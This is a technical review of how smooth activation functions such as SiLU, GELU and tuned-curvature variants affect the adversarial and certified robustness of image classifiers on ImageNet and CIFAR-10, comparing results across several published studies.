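If a discontinuous activation function deprives adversarial training of useful gradients, a smoother one might improve it. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with SiLU raised a standard network's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and slightly increased its clean accuracy. Smooth activations also helped in most later ImageNet experiments, but the gain ranges from about one to about nine percentage points, depending on how the network is trained.

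### Where ReLU's corner does harm

Xie and colleagues conjectured that the jump in ReLU's slope at zero worsens the gradients that adversarial training uses to craft adversarial images and update the weights.

For example, if a neuron's input is −0.02 for some image, ReLU's slope is 0, so the gradient doesn't show that a slightly larger input would switch the neuron on. If the input is 0.02 instead, the slope is 1, and the gradient wrongly implies that lowering the input will keep reducing the output past zero. An attack that takes one large step cannot correct these errors. The abrupt change in slope also makes the weight updates worse, because an image that puts the neuron at −0.02 contributes nothing to the update of its incoming weights, while one that puts it at 0.02 contributes in full.

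As a smooth substitute, Xie and colleagues used parametric softplus:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1 + e^{\alpha x}\right), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 10$, the slope is 0.45 at an input of −0.02 and 0.55 at 0.02. For inputs below −0.5 or above 0.5, it is within 0.01 of ReLU's slope, so the two functions differ noticeably only near zero.

### Smoothing only the backward pass

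The main experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that normally has ReLU activations. Xie and colleagues trained it for 100 passes over ImageNet against a one-step version of PGD, which could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then measured robust accuracy with PGD-200, which has the same limit but takes 200 steps of size 1.

To separate the effect of the gradients from that of the function itself, "Smooth Adversarial Training" first kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of softplus only when computing gradients. BPDA uses the same trick for attacks, but here it was used for training, and the trained model was still an ordinary ReLU network.

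| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-200) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Crafting the attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Smoothing the attacker's gradient raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, as training with stronger attacks also does. Xie and colleagues therefore tested whether the smoothed gradient strengthened a one-step attack. It reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under this attack from 16.9% to 12.9%, but an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 48.7% to 48.0%. The second comparison is closer to the conditions of adversarial training, so smoothing probably strengthened the training attacks only slightly.

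Smoothing the weight updates helped more and improved both kinds of accuracy. It also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, which suggests the optimiser found better weights. The same change made little difference to ordinary training, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.0%.

More computation did not give ReLU the same benefits. Adding a second step to the training attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Doubling the length of training raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. A two-step attack is still fairly weak, though, and ReLU has done better in later work that trained with stronger attacks.

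### Replacing ReLU throughout

Xie and colleagues then used smooth functions in the forward pass as well. Parametric softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy, 5.7 points above ReLU. Smoothing the gradients alone had already given 3.9 of those points, so most of softplus's advantage came from better training, not from the function the finished network computes. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 69.7%, 0.9 points above ReLU's.

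These functions differ from ReLU in more than smoothness. Softplus and SiLU, for instance, give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which might be the real source of the gain. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs. For all other inputs, it subtracts a slowly growing term from ReLU:

$$s(x) = x - \frac{\ln(1 + \alpha x)}{\alpha} \qquad (x \ge 0)$$

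SmoothReLU outputs zero for negative inputs. For positive inputs, its slope is $\alpha x/(1+\alpha x)$, which rises from 0 towards 1. Each layer learns its own $\alpha$, starting from 400. At that value the slope already reaches 0.8 at $x = 0.01$, so at the start of training the function is nearly ReLU, with a slightly rounded corner. SmoothReLU still reached 40.3% robust accuracy and 69.4% clean accuracy, so most of the gain doesn't require a response to negative inputs.

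Another control added a corner to a smooth function. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for negative ones. Its slope approaches $\alpha$ from the left of zero and is 1 on the right, so it has a corner at zero unless $\alpha = 1$. A variant called CELU uses $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha} - 1)$ for negative inputs. It also levels off at $-\alpha$, but its slope at zero is always 1.

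| $\alpha$ | ELU's slope at zero | ELU, robust accuracy | CELU, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 on both sides | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.2 | falls from 1.2 to 1 | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| 1.4 | falls from 1.4 to 1 | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| 1.6 | falls from 1.6 to 1 | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| 1.8 | falls from 1.8 to 1 | 34.9% | 40.9% |
| 2.0 | falls from 2 to 1 | 33.2% | 40.6% |

As its corner sharpened, ELU lost up to 7.9 points and ended up level with ReLU, while CELU never lost more than 0.5. This is strong evidence that corners harm adversarial training, although the corner isn't the only difference between the two functions. With $\alpha = 2$, ELU's slope also exceeds 1 for inputs between about −0.69 and 0, so it amplifies small changes there, which CELU never does.

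Smoothness also can't be the whole explanation. Parametric softplus and SiLU are both smooth, but they differ by 3.6 points on ImageNet, and SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU on CIFAR-10.

### Larger networks

Adversarial training benefits greatly from larger networks, so a bigger ReLU network might have made it unnecessary to change the activation. Xie and colleagues compared ReLU with SiLU in several enlarged versions of ResNet-50. The ResNeXt networks in the table are wider variants of ResNet, and resolution is the width and height of the input image in pixels.

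| Network | ReLU, robust accuracy | SiLU, robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, resolution 224 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50, resolution 380 | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
| Four times wider (ResNeXt-50) | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| Three times deeper (ResNet-152) | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| Deeper, wider and resolution 380 (ResNeXt-152) | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

Switching the original ReLU network to SiLU, without changing its size, helped more than tripling its depth and keeping ReLU. But the gain from SiLU was smallest in the largest network, which suggests that size and smoothness partly substitute for each other.

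The best results came from EfficientNet, a family of networks whose designers used an automated search to balance depth, width and resolution. With SiLU, the smallest member, B0, had 37.6% robust accuracy and the much larger B7 had 57.0%. The largest network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy with longer training and more regularisation. The same network had 84.1% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50 with SiLU.

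EfficientNet-L1 beat the previous best robust accuracy by 11.6 points, but this is weak evidence for smooth activations in general, because the earlier network already used softplus, also a smooth activation. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to SiLU's advantage over softplus and to the stronger architecture.

### From PGD to AutoAttack

Gradient masking had discredited so many defences that Xie and colleagues checked their SiLU ResNet-50 for signs of it. As expected without gradient masking, longer attacks reduced accuracy further, from 48.7% after 5 steps to 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, by which point the attack had converged. Doubling the attack budget to 8 levels lowered accuracy by more than 25 further points, and a budget of 16 defeated the network completely. Plots of the loss around images were also smoother than with ReLU.

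These checks are evidence against severe masking, but all the attacks were versions of PGD. A black-box attack or a different search method might have found errors that PGD missed. There was reason to expect the comparison to hold under a stronger test, because if ReLU degrades gradients, PGD should be less effective against the ReLU network and so overstate its robustness more than the SiLU network's. *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* (2023), a later version of the paper, gives the same figures for ResNet-50, 33.0% and 42.3%.

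*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) tested a smooth activation directly under AutoAttack, as part of a comparison between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both were trained against a one-step attack with a budget of 4 levels. The transformer was more robust, so the researchers tried to close the gap by giving ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's recipe. The transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's training collapse and its heavy data augmentation made training unstable, but its activation function, GELU, worked.

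| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S (GELU) | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

AutoAttack lowered both ResNet-50 scores but lowered ReLU's more, so the gain from GELU grew from 8.0 points under PGD to 9.1. PGD had therefore not overstated the benefit of GELU. The experiment also showed that the apparent advantage of transformers over convolutional networks, at least against AutoAttack, could come entirely from the activation function.

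### Why the gain varies

Xie co-authored both papers that found gains of about nine points, and both used similar recipes to train ResNet-50. Other researchers have found smaller gains. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) pointed out that Xie and colleagues had used weak attacks during training.

In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) converted a ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. They started each version from weights produced by ordinary training, then briefly trained it with one-step adversarial training. Changing only ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy from 28.1% to 29.6%, a difference of 15 images in their test set of 1,000. After they replaced the network's opening layers with one that cuts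 the image into separate patches, the same change raised robust accuracy from 27.4% to 33.4%. The new layer alone had not helped, so the two changes seem to work much better together.

Croce and Hein also tested attacks that were not used in training. One limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, rather than the change to each value. Under this attack, GELU alone lowered accuracy from 16.7% to 13.6%, but adding GELU to the patch-based version raised it from 35.4% to 37.6%. A smooth activation can therefore improve robustness to the attack used in training but reduce robustness to other attacks.

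*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) compared more activation functions using the same fast, one-step form of adversarial training. ResNet-50's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 30.59% with ReLU, 33.12% with GELU and 34.07% with SiLU. PReLU, which learns a slope for negative inputs but keeps the corner at zero, scored 30.38%, no better than ReLU. This again suggests that the corner matters more than the response to negative inputs. Versions of SiLU with learned parameters did slightly worse than plain SiLU.

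The number of activation functions also mattered. ConvNeXt has only one in each block of layers, which improves its clean accuracy. When Peng and colleagues tried this in ResNet-50, robust accuracy fell to an average of 24.84%, so they kept an activation after every convolution.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) report the smallest gains, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They replaced the activations in a trained ResNet-50, retrained each version for three epochs to recover from the change, and then adversarially trained it for 50 epochs against a three-step attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.0 point higher with GELU than with ReLU, and 1.8 points higher with SiLU.

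| Study | Steps in training attack | Test attack | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1 | PGD-200 | 33.0% | | 42.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | 1 | AutoAttack | 26.4% | 35.5% | |
| Croce and Hein, original opening layers | 1 | Two attacks from AutoAttack | 28.1% | 29.6% | |
| Croce and Hein, patches | 1 | Two attacks from AutoAttack | 27.4% | 33.4% | |
| Peng and colleagues | 1 | PGD-10 | 30.6% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
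| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 3 | AutoAttack | 31.6% | 32.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations improved robust accuracy in every row. Clean accuracy also rose in every case except GELU in the experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, where it fell by 0.1 points.

The gain may vary partly because the studies used different numbers of attack steps. A multi-step attack recomputes its gradient at each step, so it can recover from a misleading gradient that would make a one-step attack fail. But the studies also differ in starting weights, training length and data augmentation, and the gain was small even in one of the one-step experiments, so the cause can't be identified from the table.

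A ReLU network can also come close to the GELU result with a different training recipe. Peng and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 that reached 34.96% under AutoAttack after standard multi-step adversarial training, only half a point below Bai and colleagues' GELU network. However, its clean accuracy was 63.87%, compared with 67.38% for the GELU network, and its training attack took more compute. Part of the benefit of a smooth activation may therefore be reaching the same robustness with less compute and less loss of clean accuracy.

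### Penalising the gradient directly

The activation function matters far more in a different method of training, which uses no adversarial examples at all. If a change $\delta$ is small, it raises the loss by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. When each input value may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible rise is

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot \nabla_x L = \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$$

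Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks to keep the gradient at the input small on unmodified images, while also minimizing the ordinary loss. Earlier attempts to do this had worked poorly on large datasets, and the researchers suspected that ReLU was the cause. The gradient at the input contains the slopes of the activation functions, so reducing it by gradient descent requires their second derivatives. ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner and undefined at it, so gradient descent can't take into account how changing a neuron's input would change the activation's slope. GELU and SiLU provide this information because their slopes change gradually.

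| Activation in ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, gradient penalty | AutoAttack, gradient penalty | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty gave almost as much robustness as adversarial training when the network used a smooth activation, but a network with ReLU barely worked after training with it. Swin-B, a transformer that normally uses GELU, reached 51.58% robust accuracy with the penalty and 56.12% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was similar, and the penalty needed about 60% as much computation as adversarial training.

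A network with masked gradients would also have small gradients, so the method of testing matters. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. Both facts suggest that the robustness is real.

### Activations in the strongest robust networks

The most robust ImageNet networks in recent comparisons all use smooth activations. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four networks selected for high robust accuracy. All four were adversarially trained with a three-step attack and a budget of 4 levels, and scored on the same 1,000 images.

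| Network | Usual activation | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ReLU | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | GELU | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | GELU | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | GELU | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The exact scores depend on the sample of images. On 10,000 images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for a publicly available robust Swin-L. As in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the ReLU network lost the most accuracy when AutoAttack replaced PGD, dropping 4.3 points compared with 1.6 for each of the two largest networks.

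The comparison doesn't isolate how much GELU contributes to the top networks' robustness. Transformers and ConvNeXt already used GELU for ordinary accuracy, and these networks kept it. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L also have more than four times as many parameters as ResNet-101, and they were trained for longer with stronger data augmentation. Nobody in this comparison trained the larger networks with ReLU, which would test GELU's effect directly.

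Choices other than the activation can also add considerable robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) raised a small ConvNeXt's accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.5 points without changing its activation. Accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.6% when they started from ordinarily trained weights, to 46.5% when they added heavy data augmentation, and to 48.6% when they trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. When Peng and colleagues redesigned ResNet-50, switching to SiLU accounted for 3.2 of the 9.1 points they gained under PGD, about as much as a better balance of depth and width.

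Robust accuracy also measures only how well a network handles small changes to ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of their four networks disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. They then tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time.

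## Conflicting results on CIFAR-10 and the role of curvature

SiLU gave ResNet-50 its largest gain on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it often does worse than ReLU. Xie and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 against a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and GELU by 0.7, while SiLU and ELU lowered it. Later experiments suggest that SiLU curves too gently for this task, and that a sharper version beats ReLU by about three points. It is less clear that curvature itself is the cause, because rescaling a network's weights can cancel a change in curvature.

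### When SiLU helps and when it hurts

In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, training error was also 4.1% higher with SiLU than with ReLU, and 10.6% higher with ELU. The problem was therefore underfitting rather than poor generalisation.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) also found that softplus helps ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It suggests that smaller networks gain more from smoothness, and that activation functions whose output never goes negative work better on CIFAR-10. The results of Xie and colleagues roughly fit the second suggestion. Softplus is always positive, while GELU has a minimum of −0.17, SiLU has a minimum of −0.28, and ELU approaches −1.

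However, SiLU is sometimes more robust than ReLU on CIFAR-10 too. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, trained several networks against a ten-step attack, with and without six million synthetic images from a generative model. One was WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times wider than usual. Another was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its predictions differ between a clean image and its attacked version. The table shows SiLU's accuracy under AutoAttack minus ReLU's.

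| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| VGG-16 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | +1.5 | −4.2 |

SiLU was ahead in every case without the extra images, and did relatively worse in every case with them. We would expect this if SiLU limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Such a limit helps when data is scarce and the network overfits, but hurts when there is plenty of data. However, this doesn't explain why SiLU did very well on ImageNet, with over a million training images.

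A much larger apparent conflict rests on weak measurements. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) ranked ReLU first of eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10, with 67.96% robust accuracy compared with 38.25% for GELU. For this ranking, they used only the FGSM attack and added random noise to the attacked images, with a standard deviation about three times the attack's budget, which could disrupt the attack. The ranking also changed when the learning rate fell during training instead of staying fixed. ReLU dropped to 50.67%, and softplus came first with 58.86%. Under another attack, they report 81% accuracy for a network that scored only 78.65% on clean images, which should not happen if the attack works.

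### Curvature and overfitting

In adversarial training, models often overfit, with accuracy on attacked training images still rising after accuracy on attacked test images has started to fall. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) studied the link between activation functions and this overfitting in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\alpha$ in the adjustable form of Swish, and measured robust accuracy at the end of training with a 20-step PGD attack.

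| $\alpha$ | Curvature | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |
| ReLU | no finite value | 82.5% | 49.3% |

Low curvature nearly eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, but mainly by lowering training accuracy. Test accuracy was highest with the largest curvature tested. The advantage over ReLU was small, and when each network's training was stopped at its best point, $\alpha = 10$ beat ReLU by only 0.33 points.

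Singla and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to prefer low curvature. In a two-layer network, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input depend on the activation's second derivative. Other things being equal, a smaller change to the input can cause an error when the output curves more sharply. But other things are not equal after training, and in this experiment the networks with higher curvature were more robust on test images.

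### Tuning the curvature

Yu and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to much higher curvatures in their 2026 paper, using a family of three activation functions called RCT-AF. The first is parametric softplus, and each later one is $x$ times the slope of the previous one. The slope of softplus is $s = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, so the second function is $xs$, the adjustable Swish. All three have their maximum curvature at $x = 0$.

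| Form | Formula | Curvature | $\alpha$ for a curvature of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})/\alpha$ | $\alpha/4$ | 28 |
| Swish | $xs$ | $\alpha/2$ | 14 |
| Third form | $x\,[\,s + \alpha x\,s(1-s)\,]$ | $\alpha$ | 7 |

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every whole-number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50, using DAJAT, a method that combines adversarial training with data augmentation. When they plotted robust accuracy against curvature instead of $\alpha$, the three forms' differing curves nearly coincided, up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. At $\alpha = 50$ the softplus form reaches a curvature of only 12.5, so most of the evidence for the decline comes from the other two forms.

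The best range stayed the same when they trained the Swish form with TRADES and with a third method, DKL, and when they switched to WideResNet-28-10 or CIFAR-100. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The next table compares activation functions in ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT. Mish is another smooth function, $x\tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$.

| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
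|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no finite value | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Softplus form, tuned | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish form, tuned | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third form, tuned | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

The paper lists Mish's curvature as 0.362, but the second derivative of Mish at zero is 0.64, which is the value used here. With this correction, the accuracies of SiLU, Mish and GELU follow the order of their curvatures. ELU is a clear exception, with more curvature than any of them but by far the lowest accuracy. Curvature predicts accuracy well within the RCT-AF family but not across all activation functions.

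The tuned form of Swish beat ReLU by 3.4 points in robust accuracy and 2.0 points in clean accuracy, but in ordinary training it used about 70% more memory and took 18% longer.

Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so some of the gain could be luck. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, ten identical runs of WideResNet-28-10 gave a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23. If Yu and colleagues' runs vary as much, the best of 50 equally good settings would beat their average by about half a point by chance. Chance could then explain GELU's 0.3-point lead over ReLU, but not a gain of 3.4 points.

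An earlier paper from the same group is consistent with this range. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, presented what they described as a new activation function:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{-\alpha x}) + x$$

Since $x = \ln(e^{\alpha x})/\alpha$, the sum equals $\ln(e^{\alpha x}+1)/\alpha$, which is parametric softplus. They added clipping, which limits the input to between $-\gamma/\alpha$ and $\gamma/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 36$, which gives a curvature of 9, ResNet-18 reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. The paper gives SiLU's result as 47.45% in one place and 49.36% in another.

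This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. Because $\gamma$ stayed at about 66.7, raising $\alpha$ also narrowed the range of inputs that the function leaves unclipped, from ±13.3 at $\alpha = 5$ to ±1.85 at $\alpha = 36$. The paper's theory predicts that a measure of the network's capacity to overfit falls steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so it doesn't explain why accuracy peaks at $\alpha = 36$.

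### The proposed mechanism

Yu and colleagues explain the best range using the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. A large entry on the diagonal means the loss curves sharply as one weight changes. Earlier research has associated sharp minima with poorer generalisation, so Yu and colleagues looked for a link between activation curvature and sharpness.

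The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, target $y$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. Let $w$ be the weight from input $x_j$ to a hidden neuron, $z$ the neuron's total input, and $v$ its weight to the output. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = \big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x_j\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x_j^2$$

The second term contains the activation's second derivative, multiplied by the prediction error. Adversarial training tends to keep errors large, so this term can matter. For example, with $v = x_j = 1$, an error of 0.5 and $z = 0$, the first term is 0.25 for any $\alpha$ in the Swish form, while the second is 0.25 for SiLU ($\alpha = 1$) and 3.5 for $\alpha = 14$.

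But the second derivative is this large only near zero. At $z = 0.5$, it is 0.44 for SiLU and −0.06 for $\alpha = 14$. The effect on the whole network therefore depends on both the peak value and how often neurons receive inputs close to zero.

To test the explanation, Yu and colleagues measured the overall size of the Hessian's diagonal in trained networks. It was smallest when the activation's curvature was between 4 and 10, the same range that gave the best robustness. This match is suggestive, but the networks they measured had ordinary training, not adversarial training. The formula also doesn't directly explain why sharpness would increase when curvature falls below 4, since a smaller $\sigma''$ shrinks the second term. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results there to the activation being too close to linear, and clean accuracy did fall there too.

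### Can the weights absorb the curvature?

There is a more basic difficulty with treating curvature as the cause. By definition, $\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x) = \alpha x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha x)$, so

$$x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha x) = \frac{\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x)}{\alpha}$$

The weights on either side of the activation can supply the two factors of $\alpha$:

$$V\,\sigma_\alpha(Wx+b) = \frac{V}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha Wx + \alpha b)$$

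Suppose $\alpha = 14$ and a neuron has an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. A SiLU neuron with weights of 1.4 and 0.143 computes the same function if its bias is also 14 times larger. The same rescaling converts the softplus form and the third form to their $\alpha = 1$ versions.

Every network that uses the Swish form with a curvature of 7 therefore computes the same function as some network that uses plain SiLU, so the two have the same adversarial examples and the same robust accuracy. Since high curvature doesn't let a network represent any new functions, it must affect robustness by changing which weights training finds.

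Normalisation is one likely route. ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard deviation of 1 and then multiplies them by a learned gain. The gain usually starts at 1, so many inputs to the activation function are around that size. Over this range, SiLU's slope rises gradually, from 0.07 at −1 to 0.93 at 1. With $\alpha = 14$, nearly all of the change in slope happens between −0.3 and 0.3. A SiLU network could get the same behaviour by increasing its gains from 1 to 14, but training may never raise them that far.

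Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, can make this harder. If it applies to the gains, a gain of 14 incurs a penalty 196 times as large as a gain of 1. Gradient descent also behaves differently, because one step on a gain in the network with $\alpha = 14$ has the same effect as a step 196 times as large in its SiLU twin. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that the choice of weight decay could change robust accuracy by up to about 7 points, so effects of this size are plausible.

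Several results support the view that scale matters during training. GELU is close to Swish with $\alpha = 1.702$, which is a rescaled SiLU, yet it scored 3.6 points higher than SiLU in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Dai and colleagues trained a single $\alpha$ for the whole network. With the synthetic images, this raised the robust accuracy of a softplus WideResNet-28-10 from 49.14% to 60.94%. They attribute the benefits of learned activations partly to greater expressive power, but $\alpha$ adds none here because the weights could already produce the same functions.

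They also tested a function with two learned parameters, PSSiLU:

$$\frac{x\,\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha x) - \beta\big)}{1-\beta}$$

A penalty kept $\beta$ small, and $\beta$ had fallen to 0 by the end of training, which reduces PSSiLU to the Swish form. PSSiLU still scored 3.0 points higher than a Swish form with learned $\alpha$ on ResNet-18 and 1.6 points higher on WideResNet-28-10. Dai and colleagues conclude that the extra parameter helped optimisation. They used a single random seed for these runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

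Rescaling doesn't remove every difference between activation functions. Leaky ReLU equals $x$ for positive inputs and $kx$ for negative ones. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so rescaling the weights can't compensate for a change in $k$. When Singla and colleagues lowered $k$ from 0.5 to 0, robust accuracy rose from 52.7% to 82.5% on the training images, but only from 48.7% to 49.5% on test images. The pattern resembles their results with Swish, although leaky ReLU has a corner whenever $k$ differs from 1. The results may depend on how much the slope changes over the range of inputs that neurons actually receive. Peak curvature would then be a good guide only when those inputs have a similar scale across networks.

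This would also explain why the range from 4 to 10 is not universal. On ImageNet, SiLU beat a softplus with five times its curvature, and SmoothReLU did well after starting with a curvature of 400. A direct test, which none of these papers reports, would be to train a SiLU network whose gains start at 14 and whose learning rate and weight decay are adjusted to match. If it did as well as the tuned Swish form, curvature would be a matter of initialisation and training settings.

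### Compared with more data and larger networks

Dai and colleagues varied the activation, the data and the network in one set of experiments, so their results allow a fair comparison. The figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Activation | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only | ResNet-18, synthetic images added | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-28-10, synthetic images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
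| ReLU | 44.58% | 53.67% | 45.98% | 59.27% |
| Swish form, learned $\alpha$ | 45.45% | 55.20% | 47.03% | 60.37% |
| Softplus, learned $\alpha$ | 44.48% | 56.78% | 46.68% | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | 44.70% | 58.21% | 48.26% | 61.96% |

The synthetic images had the largest effect. With ReLU, they added 9.1 points to ResNet-18 and 13.3 to WideResNet-28-10. Switching to the larger network added 1.4 points without the synthetic images and 5.6 with them. Replacing ReLU with PSSiLU added between 0.1 and 4.5 points, and the gain on ResNet-18 almost disappeared without the synthetic images. Learned activations fit the training images more closely, so they overfit when data is limited.

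Changing the activation still adds far fewer parameters than using a larger network. With the synthetic images, PSSiLU brought ResNet-18 to within 1.1 points of a ReLU WideResNet-28-10, which has 25.3 million more parameters. But the loss from a poor activation can be larger than the gain from a good one. In the WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic images, ordinary softplus scored 10.1 points below ReLU.

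The benefit also depends on where the extra data comes from. When Dai and colleagues used 500,000 real images instead of the synthetic ones, WideResNet-28-10 reached 55.5% with ReLU, 56.1% with the learned Swish form and only 53.8% with PSSiLU. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a similar set of 500,000 images raised a WideResNet-28-10 from 50.80% to 58.41%. A network with about five times as many parameters reached only 52.91% without extra images.

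Rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, reflect this combination of factors. In 2021 the PSSiLU WideResNet-28-10 was the best network in its category there, at 61.96%. It scored 2.7 points higher than the same network with ReLU, while the synthetic images had added 13.7 points to its score.

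## Sorting activations and certified robustness

The previous sections measured robust accuracy with attacks, so a stronger attack could lower the figures. A certified network comes with a proof, for each input, that no change below a certain size can alter its answer. Designers get this proof by limiting how quickly the output can change with the input. ReLU works poorly under such a limit, so many certified networks use activation functions that sort or reflect the values they receive. The best of these networks lose little clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but about 20 percentage points on ImageNet.

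### From a Lipschitz bound to a certificate

A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so a network made only of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. A weight matrix is 1-Lipschitz if it never lengthens a vector, and ReLU is 1-Lipschitz because its slope never exceeds 1.

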